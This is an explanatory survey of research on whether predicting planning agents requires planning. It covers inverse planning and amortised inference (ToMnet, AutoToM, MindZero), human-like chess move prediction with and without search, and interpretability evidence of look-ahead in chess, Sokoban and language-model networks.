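Researchers could train such a network on 100,000 random mazes, each containing an actor with a random goal. A planner would choose the actor's moves by the softmax rule. The network would receive a maze and the path so far, and output a probability for each goal. Training would adjust the network to reduce the loss −log q, where q is the probability it gave the actor's real goal.

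Suppose many of the mazes contain a junction like the one in the earlier example, with β = 1. Among the actors that go around the wall, 98% are heading for A. If the network always gives A the probability q in these cases, its average loss is:

−0.98 × log q − 0.02 × log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest, at about 0.10, when q is 0.98, compared with 0.69 when q is 0.5 and 0.14 when q is 0.999. Training therefore pushes the network towards the same answer as inverse planning, although nobody gives it the route costs or programs it to apply Bayes' rule.

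The planner runs only once per maze in this procedure, for the actor's actual goal, because the other mazes supply information about other goals. The 100,000 plans still take a lot of computation. "Amortised" is an accounting term for spreading a cost over time, and here the computation is spread over all the answers the network gives later.

### Machine Theory of Mind

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) introduced ToMnet, an early network of this kind, in *Machine Theory of Mind*. They chose amortised inference partly because exact methods are slow and an observer has to keep up with an actor as it moves.

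ToMnet has three parts. One summarises the actor's past episodes as a short list of numbers, and another summarises the current episode. The third uses both summaries to predict the actor's next action, the object it will end up taking, and how much time it will spend in each square.

In one set of experiments, the actors moved around 11-by-11 grids with random walls and four objects. Each actor had its own preferences and planned by value iteration. ToMnet was trained only on their behaviour, but it learned to predict what a new actor would do in a new maze from its moves in other mazes. When a fifth of the actors were heavily penalised for moving, ToMnet also learned to distinguish them from the rest. If an actor had gone a long way for an object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for that object again from any starting point. If the actor had taken the nearest object, ToMnet mostly predicted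 that it would take whatever was near.

Other actors could see only the squares around them and had to visit a certain square before taking an object. The objects sometimes swapped places when the actor reached that square. If the swap happened out of its sight, the actor went on as though nothing had changed. ToMnet saw the whole maze, but it correctly predicted that distant swaps would affect the actor's next move much less than nearby ones, even when its training had included no swaps.

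These actors were themselves trained networks, and some had no memory. ToMnet sorted the sighted actors without memory into two groups. One group followed walls on the left and the other followed walls on the right, a difference the researchers had not known about. A trained observer can therefore learn to predict both actors that plan and actors that follow simple rules, whereas an inverse-planning model assumes that actors plan.

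### Language models that supply the hypotheses

ToMnet learned about actors in small grids and cannot interpret a story about a florist. Language models can, and several hybrid methods use them to supply the hypotheses and probabilities that researchers used to specify by hand. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automate almost the whole procedure:

1. A language model extracts the events from a story and proposes the fewest mental states needed to answer a question about it.
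2. It suggests a few possible values for each mental state, and AutoToM drops the unlikely ones.
3. It estimates each probability that Bayes' rule needs, such as the probability of an action given a goal and a belief.
4. If the answer is too uncertain, AutoToM adds another variable or an earlier moment and tries again.

In one story, a florist, Kavya, sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet. AutoToM's initial model leaves out her actions and gives a probability of 0.50 that she thinks the roses are fresh. AutoToM scores a model as the negative of its uncertainty, minus a small penalty for complexity, which gives −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733 here. This score is too low, so AutoToM adds her goal and her action. Her action suggests that she thinks the roses are fresh, because someone who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely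 to use roses she knows are damaged.

AutoToM answered 80.9% of questions correctly across five benchmarks. GPT-4o, the language model it used, answered 63.4% correctly when asked directly. A version in which researchers chose the variables reached 82.7%, so automating that choice lowered accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points.

AutoToM keeps Bayes' rule but replaces the explicit planner with a language model, which estimates the probability of an action given a goal.

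*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) shows how much Bayes' rule contributes. In its task, an actor passes an open Chinese restaurant, goes far enough to see that a Japanese one is closed, and returns to the Chinese one. This suggests that the actor likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. When GPT-4o weighed 20 hypotheses directly, it gave this hypothesis a probability of 1.2%, less than the 5% it would get if all were equally likely. When GPT-4o only estimated how likely each action was under each hypothesis, and a program applied Bayes' rule, the probability rose to 48.4%.

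In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) improve the estimates of action probabilities. They train a small language model on behaviour in a simulated home, then use the change in its estimates to correct those of a much larger model. If training raises the small model's probability for an action from 0.2 to 0.4, this doubles the large model's probability for that action, and all the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one. The method scored 81.3% on MMToM-QA, a benchmark about people searching for objects at home, compared with 93.0% for people.

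Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, later reached 95.0% on the same benchmark by recording which events each person could have known about. In a separate test where objects moved while the person was not looking, adding this record raised accuracy about the person's beliefs from 22% to 99%. Those errors came from crediting the person with knowledge they did not have, so better planning would not have fixed them.

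### MindZero

Hybrid methods usually need many calls to a language model for each answer, which makes them slow. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a small language model to infer goals in a single pass, using a form of inverse planning only to score its answers during training:

1. The model receives the actor's moves so far and writes down several possible goals with a probability for each.
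2. A scorer estimates how probable the moves would be if the actor had each goal. In a gridworld where the actor brings two objects together, the scorer is a planner. In household tasks, it is a larger language model, which also rates how plausible each goal is.
3. The scores determine a reward, and reinforcement learning makes answers with higher rewards more likely.

Nobody has to label the actor's real goals, and the trained model no longer needs the scorer. If q is the probability the model gives to a goal, the reward is:

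reward = Σ q × [log P(actions | goal) + log P(goal)] − Σ q × log q

The first sum favours goals that explain the actions and were plausible to begin with. The second is the entropy of the answer, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over several goals.

Suppose the actor goes around the wall at the junction, with the same costs, priors and β as before. The model's reward is −2.07 if it gives A and B equal probabilities, and −0.82 if it is certain of A. The reward is highest, at −0.80, when the model gives A a probability of 0.98, which is the inverse planner's answer. Without the entropy term, the model would do best by being certain of A.

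Zhang, Lu and colleagues first tested the models on questions with two possible answers. Training with MindZero multiplied the models' accuracy by 1.7 to 2.5. In the gridworld, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 95.0%. These ratios overstate the improvement, because all the untrained models scored below the 50% expected from guessing. On the household questions, MindZero's best score was 77.8%. AutoToM scored 80.2% with Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model from Google, but between 51% and 55% with the same small models that MindZero used.

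In a second set of tests, a helper used the inferred goals to assist a simulated person. The speedup is the time the person needs alone divided by the time with help, minus one.

| Source of the goals | Speedup in the gridworld | Speedup in the household |
|---|---|---|
| Small models before training | −0.1% and 1.4% | 1.7% to 2.3% |
| Large models | 0% to 1.0% | 9.4% to 17.7% |
| Small models trained with MindZero | 23.0% and 24.5% | 4.3%, 17.4% and 19.1% |

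GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave no speedup in the gridworld because their guesses kept changing, so the helper kept changing direction. However, the comparison was not quite fair, because MindZero's prompt explained that the person always picks up the nearer object first, and the other models did not get this hint. Neither large model is still among the strongest, so newer ones may also do better.

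The household result is more convincing, although the lead over Gemini 3 Flash is small and there were only 16 test episodes. In another experiment, 12 people did household tasks in the simulator. MindZero made them 19.7% faster and Gemini 3 Flash made them 23.4% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. The same small model without MindZero's training made them 2.6% faster.

Removing the entropy term from the reward cut the household speedup from 19.1% to 5.2%, and allowing only one goal per answer cut it to 10.3%. A helper that commits to a goal too early can waste time on the wrong one.

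MindZero learned to infer goals, but the helper still plans. In the gridworld, the helper computes the value of each of its possible actions for each goal and weights these values by the goals' probabilities. In the household, a planner also chooses the helper's actions, and another algorithm carries the inferred goals over from one step to the next. MindZero does not predict the actor's next move. Predicting it would still require a way to get from goals to actions, such as a planner or a network like ToMnet.

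### The argument from new situations

The main argument that trained networks cannot fully replace a planner is:

1. Goals and situations can combine in a practically unlimited number of ways.
2. A trained predictor has stored a finite number of answers.
3. So it will meet cases for which it has no stored answer.
4. In those cases, it can predict an actor that plans only by working out where the actor's options lead.
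5. So a predictor that does well in new cases must plan.

MindZero's gridworld has 100 squares and eight objects, which can be arranged in about 7.5 × 10¹⁵ ways, not counting walls. Yet after training on only 800 episodes, the network answered questions about 100 others with 95.0% accuracy. It does not need a stored answer for each case because its weights define a calculation that works for any input, much as the rules of addition give the sum of two numbers that nobody has added before.

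That calculation need not be planning. The gridworld has at most 20 obstacles, so an observer could probably answer many of the questions by choosing the object that the actor has moved towards. Zhang, Lu and colleagues did not test such a rule.

A more serious limit is that a network that answers in a single pass can carry out only a fixed number of computational steps. If each layer did one round of value iteration, a 12-layer network would compute the right values for states up to 12 moves from the goal but could get them wrong for states further away. Real networks may use better methods, such as joining short routes into longer ones, but a fixed number of layers probably still limits how many moves ahead they can compute.

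Some evidence suggests that language models have such a limit. When Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues gave them planning tasks in a simulated home, models with 8 and 70 billion parameters became less accurate as the number of steps increased, while one with 405 billion parameters did not. The tasks tested planning rather than predicting someone else, and the largest model might also have become less accurate on longer tasks. The results suggest that a trained predictor is more likely to fail because a case requires looking far ahead than because it is new.

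The claim that only planning can handle new cases also depends on what is new about them. ToMnet predicted the behavior of actors absent from its training data, including their mistakes about swaps that were also absent from it. MindZero was trained on simulated people and then helped real ones. MindZero's household tests are weaker evidence of transfer to new places, because one of the two test apartments was also used in training.

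ToMnet predicted unfamiliar kinds of actor less well. In its simplest test, every actor chose its moves at random, but some kinds nearly always made the same move and others varied a lot. A ToMnet trained on one kind did worse at predicting the others. Exact Bayesian inference with the same mistaken expectations did worse in the same way, so the errors came from those expectations rather than from using a network to approximate inference. An inverse planner with the wrong β would have a similar problem.

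### Copying actions or inferring rewards

If planning is what makes predictions transfer, then behaviour cloning, which copies recorded actions, should do worse in new places than an observer that infers what the actor wants. The junction example fits this prediction, because when someone opens the wall beyond the gap, an observer that has inferred the goal can plan again, while a network trained only on trips around the wall has learned nothing that would change its prediction. ROTE, a method that writes programs, also handled a new layout better than behaviour cloning did, though ROTE does not infer rewards either.

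However, what a network learns from predicting actions depends heavily on how varied its training is. ToMnet also learned by predicting recorded actions, but from many actors in many mazes. When Rabinowitz and colleagues restricted its summary of each actor to two numbers, actors that preferred the same object ended up with similar numbers, even when ToMnet had trained only to predict the next action. To copy many different actors in changing mazes, a network has to keep track of what each one wants, so behaviour cloning can lead to a form of reward inference.

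A fair comparison would train both kinds of observer on the same mazes, then test them in mazes that require longer detours than any in training. The observer that infers rewards could run its planner for longer, while the network would have to generalize from the shorter detours it had seen. If the network failed only on the longest detours, that would suggest it had learned an approximation that works well for shorter ones.

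If the network succeeded in new cases, it might have learned to plan within its single pass, so its success would not show whether predicting agents requires a planner. The same uncertainty arises with chess networks that choose strong moves without search.

### What general agents must contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make part of the argument from new situations precise. In *General agents contain world models*, they prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned what its actions do. They consider a finite, fully observable environment where every state is reachable from every other and the effects of actions follow fixed probabilities. The agent accepts goals of up to n subgoals in sequence, including goals it can achieve in either of two ways. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

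Someone who can observe the agent's choices for different goals can then estimate P, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. The error is at most:

√(2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for an agent that can handle 11 subgoals and 0.07 for one that can handle 101.

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose a gate opens 70% of the time when the agent pushes it. The agent has to push it ten times, and its first action commits it to the goal of the gate opening either at most r times or more than r times. When r is 6, the gate has a 65% chance of opening more than 6 times, so a competent agent chooses "more". When r is 7, the chance of it opening more than 7 times is only 38%, so the agent switches to "at most". The switch at 7 out of 10 shows that the gate opens about 70% of the time.

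The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main result to agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below one half, and to environments the agent cannot fully see.

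Both proofs are about agents that act, but the result carries over to some predictors. Suppose a predictor can take any goal of this kind and give the exact probabilities of a competent actor's next actions. Someone who sampled actions from these predictions and carried them out would be as competent as the actor. Cifuentes's theorem would apply to this behaviour, so the predictions must contain enough information to work out what each action does.

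Few predictors meet these conditions. In ToMnet, each actor preferred one of four objects, and none had a goal such as pushing a gate ten times and counting how often it opened. A predictor that covers only a few goals could leave out much of the environment.

Even a predictor that met the conditions would not have to be a planner, because it might not use its model of what actions do to compare options. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem does not show what the agent uses its model for. Since the proof depends only on the agent's choices, it also applies to a version of Block's lookup machine that stores the best action for every goal and history. Cifuentes describes another agent that hardly plans. It chooses the better bet with its first action and then moves at random, which achieves the test goals as often as possible because they have no time limit. This agent has to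 know how often the gate opens, but it doesn't have to work out a route there.

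## Predicting human chess moves with and without search

Chess is the best-measured test of whether predicting a planner requires planning. Players compare possible continuations before they move, and the website Lichess has recorded more than a billion of their games, along with each player's skill rating. Researchers can also add or remove a predictor's search procedure without changing anything else.

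Players' Elo ratings run from about 500 for beginners to about 3000 for the strongest players. Researchers usually measure success by move-matching accuracy, the percentage of positions in which the predictor's top-ranked move is the one the player made. No predictor could reach 100%, because players with the same rating often make different moves in the same position. Researchers usually leave out the opening moves, which many players have memorised, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock.

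### Engines and imitators

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) tested how well Stockfish, a leading chess engine (a program built to win), predicts human moves. At search depths from 1 to 15, it matched between 33% and 41% of them. Every version matched strong players better than weak ones, and the deepest searches gave the best predictions at almost every skill level. This suggests that weaker players don't differ from stronger ones mainly in how far they look ahead, since a shallow search should then match them best.

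This is evidence against the simplest form of the idea that a weaker actor plans in the same way as a stronger one but stops earlier. Stockfish always plays the move it rates highest and evaluates positions in its own way, so the result is only weak evidence against models such as SIPS, which also allow for noise in the actor's search.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues then built Maia, which has the same kind of neural network as the engine Leela Chess Zero but is trained to predict human moves instead of winning ones. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating range. Maia predicted up to 52.9% of moves correctly, compared with 46% for the best version of Leela, and each version did best on players rated close to those in its training games. Maia also predicted serious mistakes better than Leela did.

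Maia made these predictions without search. Adding ten rollouts, in which the program explores possible continuations, lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and further rollouts made no difference. Giving Maia the previous six moves by each player raised accuracy by about 3 points.

### Search that stays close to human play

A year later, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added search to the same Maia models and improved their predictions. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores one line of play at a time. At each position, it tries the move a with the highest value of:

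Q(a) + c × τ(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions reached so far by playing a, and τ(a) is the probability Maia assigns to a. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried a, and N is the total for all moves. The constant c controls how closely the search follows Maia. The prediction is the move the search tried most often.

Suppose Maia gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.3, while the search consistently values A at 0.1 and B at 0.3. After 50 rollouts with c = 5, the search has tried A about 32 times and still predicts A. With c = 0.5, it has tried B about 40 times and predicts B.

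The table shows accuracy with 50 rollouts when each model predicted players from its own rating range.

| Players' rating | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100–1199 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| 1500–1599 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| 1900–1999 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |

Search improved accuracy when it stayed close to Maia's predictions and reduced it otherwise. The best setting added 0.2 points for the weakest group and 1.1 for the strongest. The earlier loss may have occurred because the search strayed too far from human play, although that loss was larger than any in the table. In Go, a similar search raised accuracy on professional games from 57.8% to 58.5%.

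Jacob and colleagues think search helps more with stronger players because those players plan more deeply. Search may instead make up for what the network failed to learn. Without search, the version of Maia trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 plays clearly worse than they do. The improvement from search was also larger when a model predicted players rated above its training range, which fits either explanation.

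### Allie and Maia-3

Most online games are fast, so a fixed amount of search may be too much for some moves and too little for others. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with Allie, a network that processes a game as a sequence of moves, as a language model processes text. Allie predicts the next move, how long a human would spend on it, and the result of the game. The number of rollouts in its search is proportional to the predicted time and averages 50.

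On a test set of 884,049 positions, this adaptive search raised Allie's accuracy from 55.7% to 55.9%, or about 1,800 more correct predictions. The advantage appeared at ratings of 2300 and above.

Search made a much bigger difference to how well Allie played than to how accurately it predicted moves. In live games against opponents rated around 2500, Allie performed like a player rated 2136 without search, 2318 with a fixed amount of search and 2528 with adaptive search. Some of the weakness without search came from choosing moves at random according to their predicted probabilities, but always choosing the most probable move raised the performance rating only to 2260. Search can improve strength much more than accuracy because a blunder can lose a game but counts as only one wrong prediction out of many. Average accuracy can therefore obscure poor predictions in the positions where calculation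 matters most.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) then introduced Maia-3, which predicts human moves without search and was more accurate than Allie on Allie's own test set. Maia-3 is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token. Its input also includes the seven previous positions and both players' ratings.

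| Predictor | Search | Accuracy on Allie's test set |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, 79 million parameters | No | 57.1% |
| Maia-3, 23 million parameters | No | 56.6% |
| Allie, 355 million parameters | Yes | 55.9% |
| Allie, 355 million parameters | No | 55.7% |
| Maia-2, one network for all ratings | No | 52.0% |
| Maia, version closest to the player's rating | No | 51.6% |

The largest Maia-3 beat Allie with search by 1.2 points, six times what search had added to Allie. A network can therefore improve by more than search had added without anyone programming it to look ahead. Maia-3 has a different design and learned from more recent games, so the comparison does not show that search is useless for prediction.

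### Adding search to Maia-3

Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, tested whether search could still improve Maia-3. Matilda takes the 16 moves that the 23-million-parameter Maia-3 considers most probable, has Stockfish search and score each one, and passes the scores to a small network. This network gives each move an adjustment δ, and the new probabilities are:

P(move) ∝ P(move according to Maia-3) × exp(δ)

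Suppose Maia-3 gives one move a probability of 0.6, another 0.3 and the rest 0.1 in total. The search finds that the first move loses a piece, and the small network gives it a δ of −1.5 and leaves the others unchanged. The first move's probability falls to 0.25 and the second's rises to 0.56.

Carlson measured the percentage reduction in average log loss, the same kind of loss used to train an amortised network. The first column of results below compares the full system with Maia-3. The other two come from a smaller experiment, in which Carlson trained versions of Matilda with and without an engine's scores, all on the same data.

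| Players' rating | Full Matilda against Maia-3 | Effect of Stockfish's scores | Effect of Leela's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2800–2900 | 4.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2900–3000 | 11.9% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Over 3000 | 21.9% | 9.6% | 6.6% |

In fast games between players rated over 3000, Matilda raised prediction accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. Search helped most when the move Maia-3 predicted was a tactical mistake that the player avoided. In those positions, it cut the prediction loss by 41%. The version of Matilda without an engine improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%, so the extra training on strong players' games explains little of the gain.

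For players rated between 2500 and 2800, Matilda improved on Maia-3 by less than 0.6%. Nearly all of their positions came from fast games for which Carlson had no search scores, so this small improvement doesn't show that search is unhelpful for predicting these players. For slower games in the 2700–2800 range, which did have scores, the improvement was 6.8%. But Maia-3 had trained only on fast games, so some of that improvement may come from learning how people play with more time.

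The results for the very best players also call for some caution. The group rated over 3000 had only 105 people, although predictions improved for 91% of them. Engine accounts and accounts flagged for breaking Lichess's rules made up at least three quarters of the raw data at this level. Carlson removed them, but any undetected cheats would make search look more useful than it is. Honest players may also have learned moves from engines.

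In Carlson's Go experiments, search made almost no difference to predictions of amateurs' moves, but it reduced the loss by 1.8% for professional games from 2014–15 and by 2.2% for those from 2025. The earlier professionals could not have memorised moves from today's Go engines, so memorisation cannot explain the whole effect.

However, Matilda's search does not simulate a human's search. Stockfish calculates far more than any player, and its scores give the small network a measure of how good each move is. These scores should help the network predict the moves of people who usually find good ones, whether by calculating or by recognising a familiar pattern.

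### Strong play without search

Engines once depended on search for their strength, but networks can now play very well without it. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers on a strong engine's evaluations. Monroe and colleagues compared the largest of these with a new network they had trained for the chess engine Leela. The Ruoss network reached a rating of 2299 and solved 94.2% of 10,000 puzzles, while the Leela network reached 2374 and solved 93.5%.

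The two networks worked without search in different senses. Leela's network gave its move in a single pass. The program running Ruoss and colleagues' network scored every legal move and chose the best, which is one step of planning with learned values, much like an observer comparing routes using a table of stored distances. Both networks also learned from search. Ruoss and colleagues used an engine's evaluations, and Monroe and colleagues used games that Leela had played with search. The planning had therefore been done in advance, as in amortised inference, but the results don't show whether the networks had also learned to look ahead.

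### Look-ahead inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, investigated this in an earlier 15-layer Leela network with its external search switched off. They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn takes it, and White's rook then gives checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move, the third move counting both sides.

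The researchers changed each puzzle slightly, for example by moving one piece, so that the best move was different. They ran the network on both versions and copied the activations for a single square from the changed version into the original. If this made the network much less likely to choose the right move, the original activations for that square must have held information that the choice depended on.

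The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's landing square and the changed square, the most influential of the other squares produced an average reduction of only 0.55.

Attention heads move information between squares, and Jenner and colleagues also found one that often moved it from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting one number in this head to zero was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A simple probe could read the third move's landing square from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

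These experiments show that future moves influence the network's choice, at least in hard puzzles. But the puzzles are far from typical. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The experiments also followed only the best line of play, so they did not test whether the network compares that line with others.

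*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer and branching lines. The same attention head also carried information from the fifth and seventh moves, although a probe could decode the seventh only weakly. For the branching lines, Cruz used 609 puzzles, each with two first moves that the network rated about equally. Disrupting the landing square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as would be expected if the network compares the two lines.

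Cruz does not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. The network handled different patterns of moves differently, and some attention heads mattered mainly when checkmate was near, so it might have learned many tactical patterns that include later moves, without a general method of searching. Even that would be look-ahead in a limited sense, because information about a later move changes the choice of the current one.

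A program with no search outside its network may therefore still look ahead inside it. Maia-3's accuracy shows that predicting players who plan does not require external search, but it does not show whether Maia-3 looks ahead internally. The experiments on Leela cannot settle this either, because Leela was trained to play strong moves, while Maia-3 was trained to predict human moves, including bad ones.

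### Inside the predictors of human moves

Two 2026 studies examined the human-move predictors. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside Maia-2 when it predicts a weaker player's moves. They collected more than a million positions where Maia-2 predicted a blunder at low rating settings and the best move at high ones. For each position, only the rating changed, while the board and the network's weights stayed the same.

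Researchers first trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from Maia-2's activations. Average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the player's rating. So when Maia-2 predicts that a weak player will overlook a threat, its activations still contain information about that threat.

The researchers then retrained only Maia-2's output layer, separately for each of 71 concepts. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. Training the layer only on activations from the highest rating setting still gave 80.0%, so most of the improvement did not depend on training with low-rating activations. In another test, they amplified internal features associated with each concept without changing the model's weights. The share of best moves rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features.

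Maia-2 therefore seems to represent information about the position even when predicting weak players, but to use it differently. An observer built this way would differ from one that imitates a weak player by stopping its own search early. However, all 172 concepts describe the current board, so the study did not test whether Maia-2 represents future moves. The retrained layers also often did worse than the original on positions involving other concepts, and the study used positions where Maia-2 could already find the best move at its highest setting.

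Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied where Maia-3's computation happens. The network has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 16 attention heads in each. Litman removed the output of one head at a time, at rating settings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much this changed the score of a given move. The average depth of the computation is then:

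average depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

Suppose the heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 3 and those in layer 5 an effect of 1. The average depth is (2 × 3 + 5 × 1) / 4 = 2.75. If a higher rating raises the effect in layer 5 to 3 and leaves layer 2 unchanged, the average depth rises to 3.5.

Knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, showed a similar pattern. The average depth rose by 0.88 layers between ratings of 700 and 2500. One head in layer 2 had about the same effect at all ratings, while two heads in layers 5 and 7 became four to eight times as influential and ended up with 30% of the total effect. For forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, the depth rose by 0.52 to 0.55 layers.

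Litman compares this shift with a finding about people. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden and colleagues found that players plan further ahead as they gain expertise, and that this accounts for much of their improvement. But in older research recounted by Carlson, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters calculate little more than weaker players, and William Chase and Herbert Simon attributed the masters' advantage to perception. Search helped Maia, Allie and Maia-3 most when predicting strong players, which fits the newer finding fairly well. It does not contradict the older research, though, because a master could recognise a good move that a network needs search to find.

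The comparison with Maia-3's layers is much weaker. A deeper layer is a later stage of computation, which need not represent a later move in the game. Quiet moves with no threats also shifted deeper as the rating rose, and so did blunders, even as the network gave the blunders lower probabilities. After subtracting the shift for the best other move in each position, the shift was about the same for checkmates in one, two and three moves, although it should have been larger for puzzles with longer solutions if it reflected longer look-ahead.

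Neither study used the kind of experiment that revealed look-ahead in Leela. Researchers could try it on Maia-3, using puzzles in which the first move works only because of a later one, and in which Maia-3 predicts the right first move at a high rating but a mistake at a low rating. They could then disrupt Maia-3's internal representation of the square where the later move lands, at both ratings. If this made the right first move less probable only at the high rating, Maia-3 would be looking further ahead when it predicts stronger players. If it made the move less probable at both ratings, Maia-3 would be representing the later move even when it predicts that a weak player will miss it, much as Maia-2 does with threats.

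## Signs of planning inside language models and other networks

Nobody programmed Leela's chess network to look ahead, but its choice of move depends partly on moves that could come later. Researchers understand better how this can happen in networks that solve box-pushing puzzles. Those networks plan only their own moves, however, and whether a network trained to predict people works out their plans is a separate question.

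### The box-pushing agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent moves around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. It cannot pull the boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied an agent that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of what its moves do.

The researchers guessed that an agent that planned would store, for each square, the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it, or "never" in either case. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square, and the researchers trained probes to read the two directions from these numbers. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. Drawn as arrows, the readings mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

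Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent follows these plans by editing them. To make an edit, they added a probe's weights for a direction to the network's numbers for a square. In 200 levels where the agent could take a short or a long route, it normally took the short one. They added "never" to squares on the short route and a direction to the start of the long one. The agent then solved the puzzle by the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on which layer they edited. In another 200 levels, where a box had a short and a long route, the edits worked in 56% to 81% of trials. Random edits of similar size worked in 4% to 34%.

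The plans also change before the agent acts on them. In some levels, the agent first plans a direct route for a box, then switches to a longer one because the direct one is not feasible. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans became more accurate. During training, it began to benefit from such pauses at about the time the plans became readable.

The agent extends several routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, much like an algorithm called bidirectional search. Searching from both ends can take much less computation than searching from one. If every position leads to three new ones, a search eight steps deep ends with 3⁸ = 6,561 positions, while two four-step searches that meet in the middle end with a total of 2 × 3⁴ = 162.

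Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced this process to the weights of a similar network. Many of its memory channels each represent a direction, and a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will leave the square in that direction. The weights between channels pass high values to the next square, so they encode the effect of a move. Obstacles add negative values, which spread back along a route and erase its last steps, and another route can then replace it. If two routes conflict, the one with the stronger values suppresses the other. Wiping these channels' memory cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while wiping the remaining channels' memory cut it by 10.5%.

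This counts as planning under Bush and colleagues' definition. It may not be search, though, because the network may choose between conflicting routes by the strength of their values alone, without comparing the outcomes of complete plans.

### Language models as models of agents

Language models learn to predict text, and people write text for a purpose. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas argued that these models can infer what a writer probably believes and wants, and that these inferences affect the words the models produce next. He made the claim in a narrow sense and described the models of the time as error-prone.

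A language model could plan the text it is about to write, or it could work out what a character in that text would plan to do. On Andreas's view, these two kinds of planning overlap slightly, because a poet may choose a rhyme before finishing the line, and a model predicts the poet's words better if it guesses the rhyme early. But a model could guess the rhyme without being able to work out which way a character would walk around a wall.

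### Choosing a rhyme in advance

The best-known evidence that a model plans its own text comes from the AI company Anthropic. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues gave its model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme. The model's second line ended with "like a starving rabbit", and features for "rabbit" were active before it wrote that line. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, the line ended with "a powerful habit" when the researchers suppressed those features. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed. "Habit" may have been an alternative from the start, or it may have emerged only after the "rabbit" features were suppressed.

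In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) turned this result into two requirements for latent planning. The model's representation of a later word must cause it to write that word, which they call forward planning. The representation must also cause the model to write earlier text that prepares for the word, which they call backward planning.

In their simplest test, a model completes the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to anticipate "accountant" to write "an" instead of "a". In the Qwen-3 family of open models, the two smallest always wrote "a", while the one with 14 billion parameters got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activations by five made "an" more likely in models that had failed.

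The same models met only the first requirement when they wrote couplets. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another rhyme, and the larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but these changes did not make the new rhyme more likely. With the edit in place, a model was just as likely to produce the new rhyme after its original words as after the changed ones.

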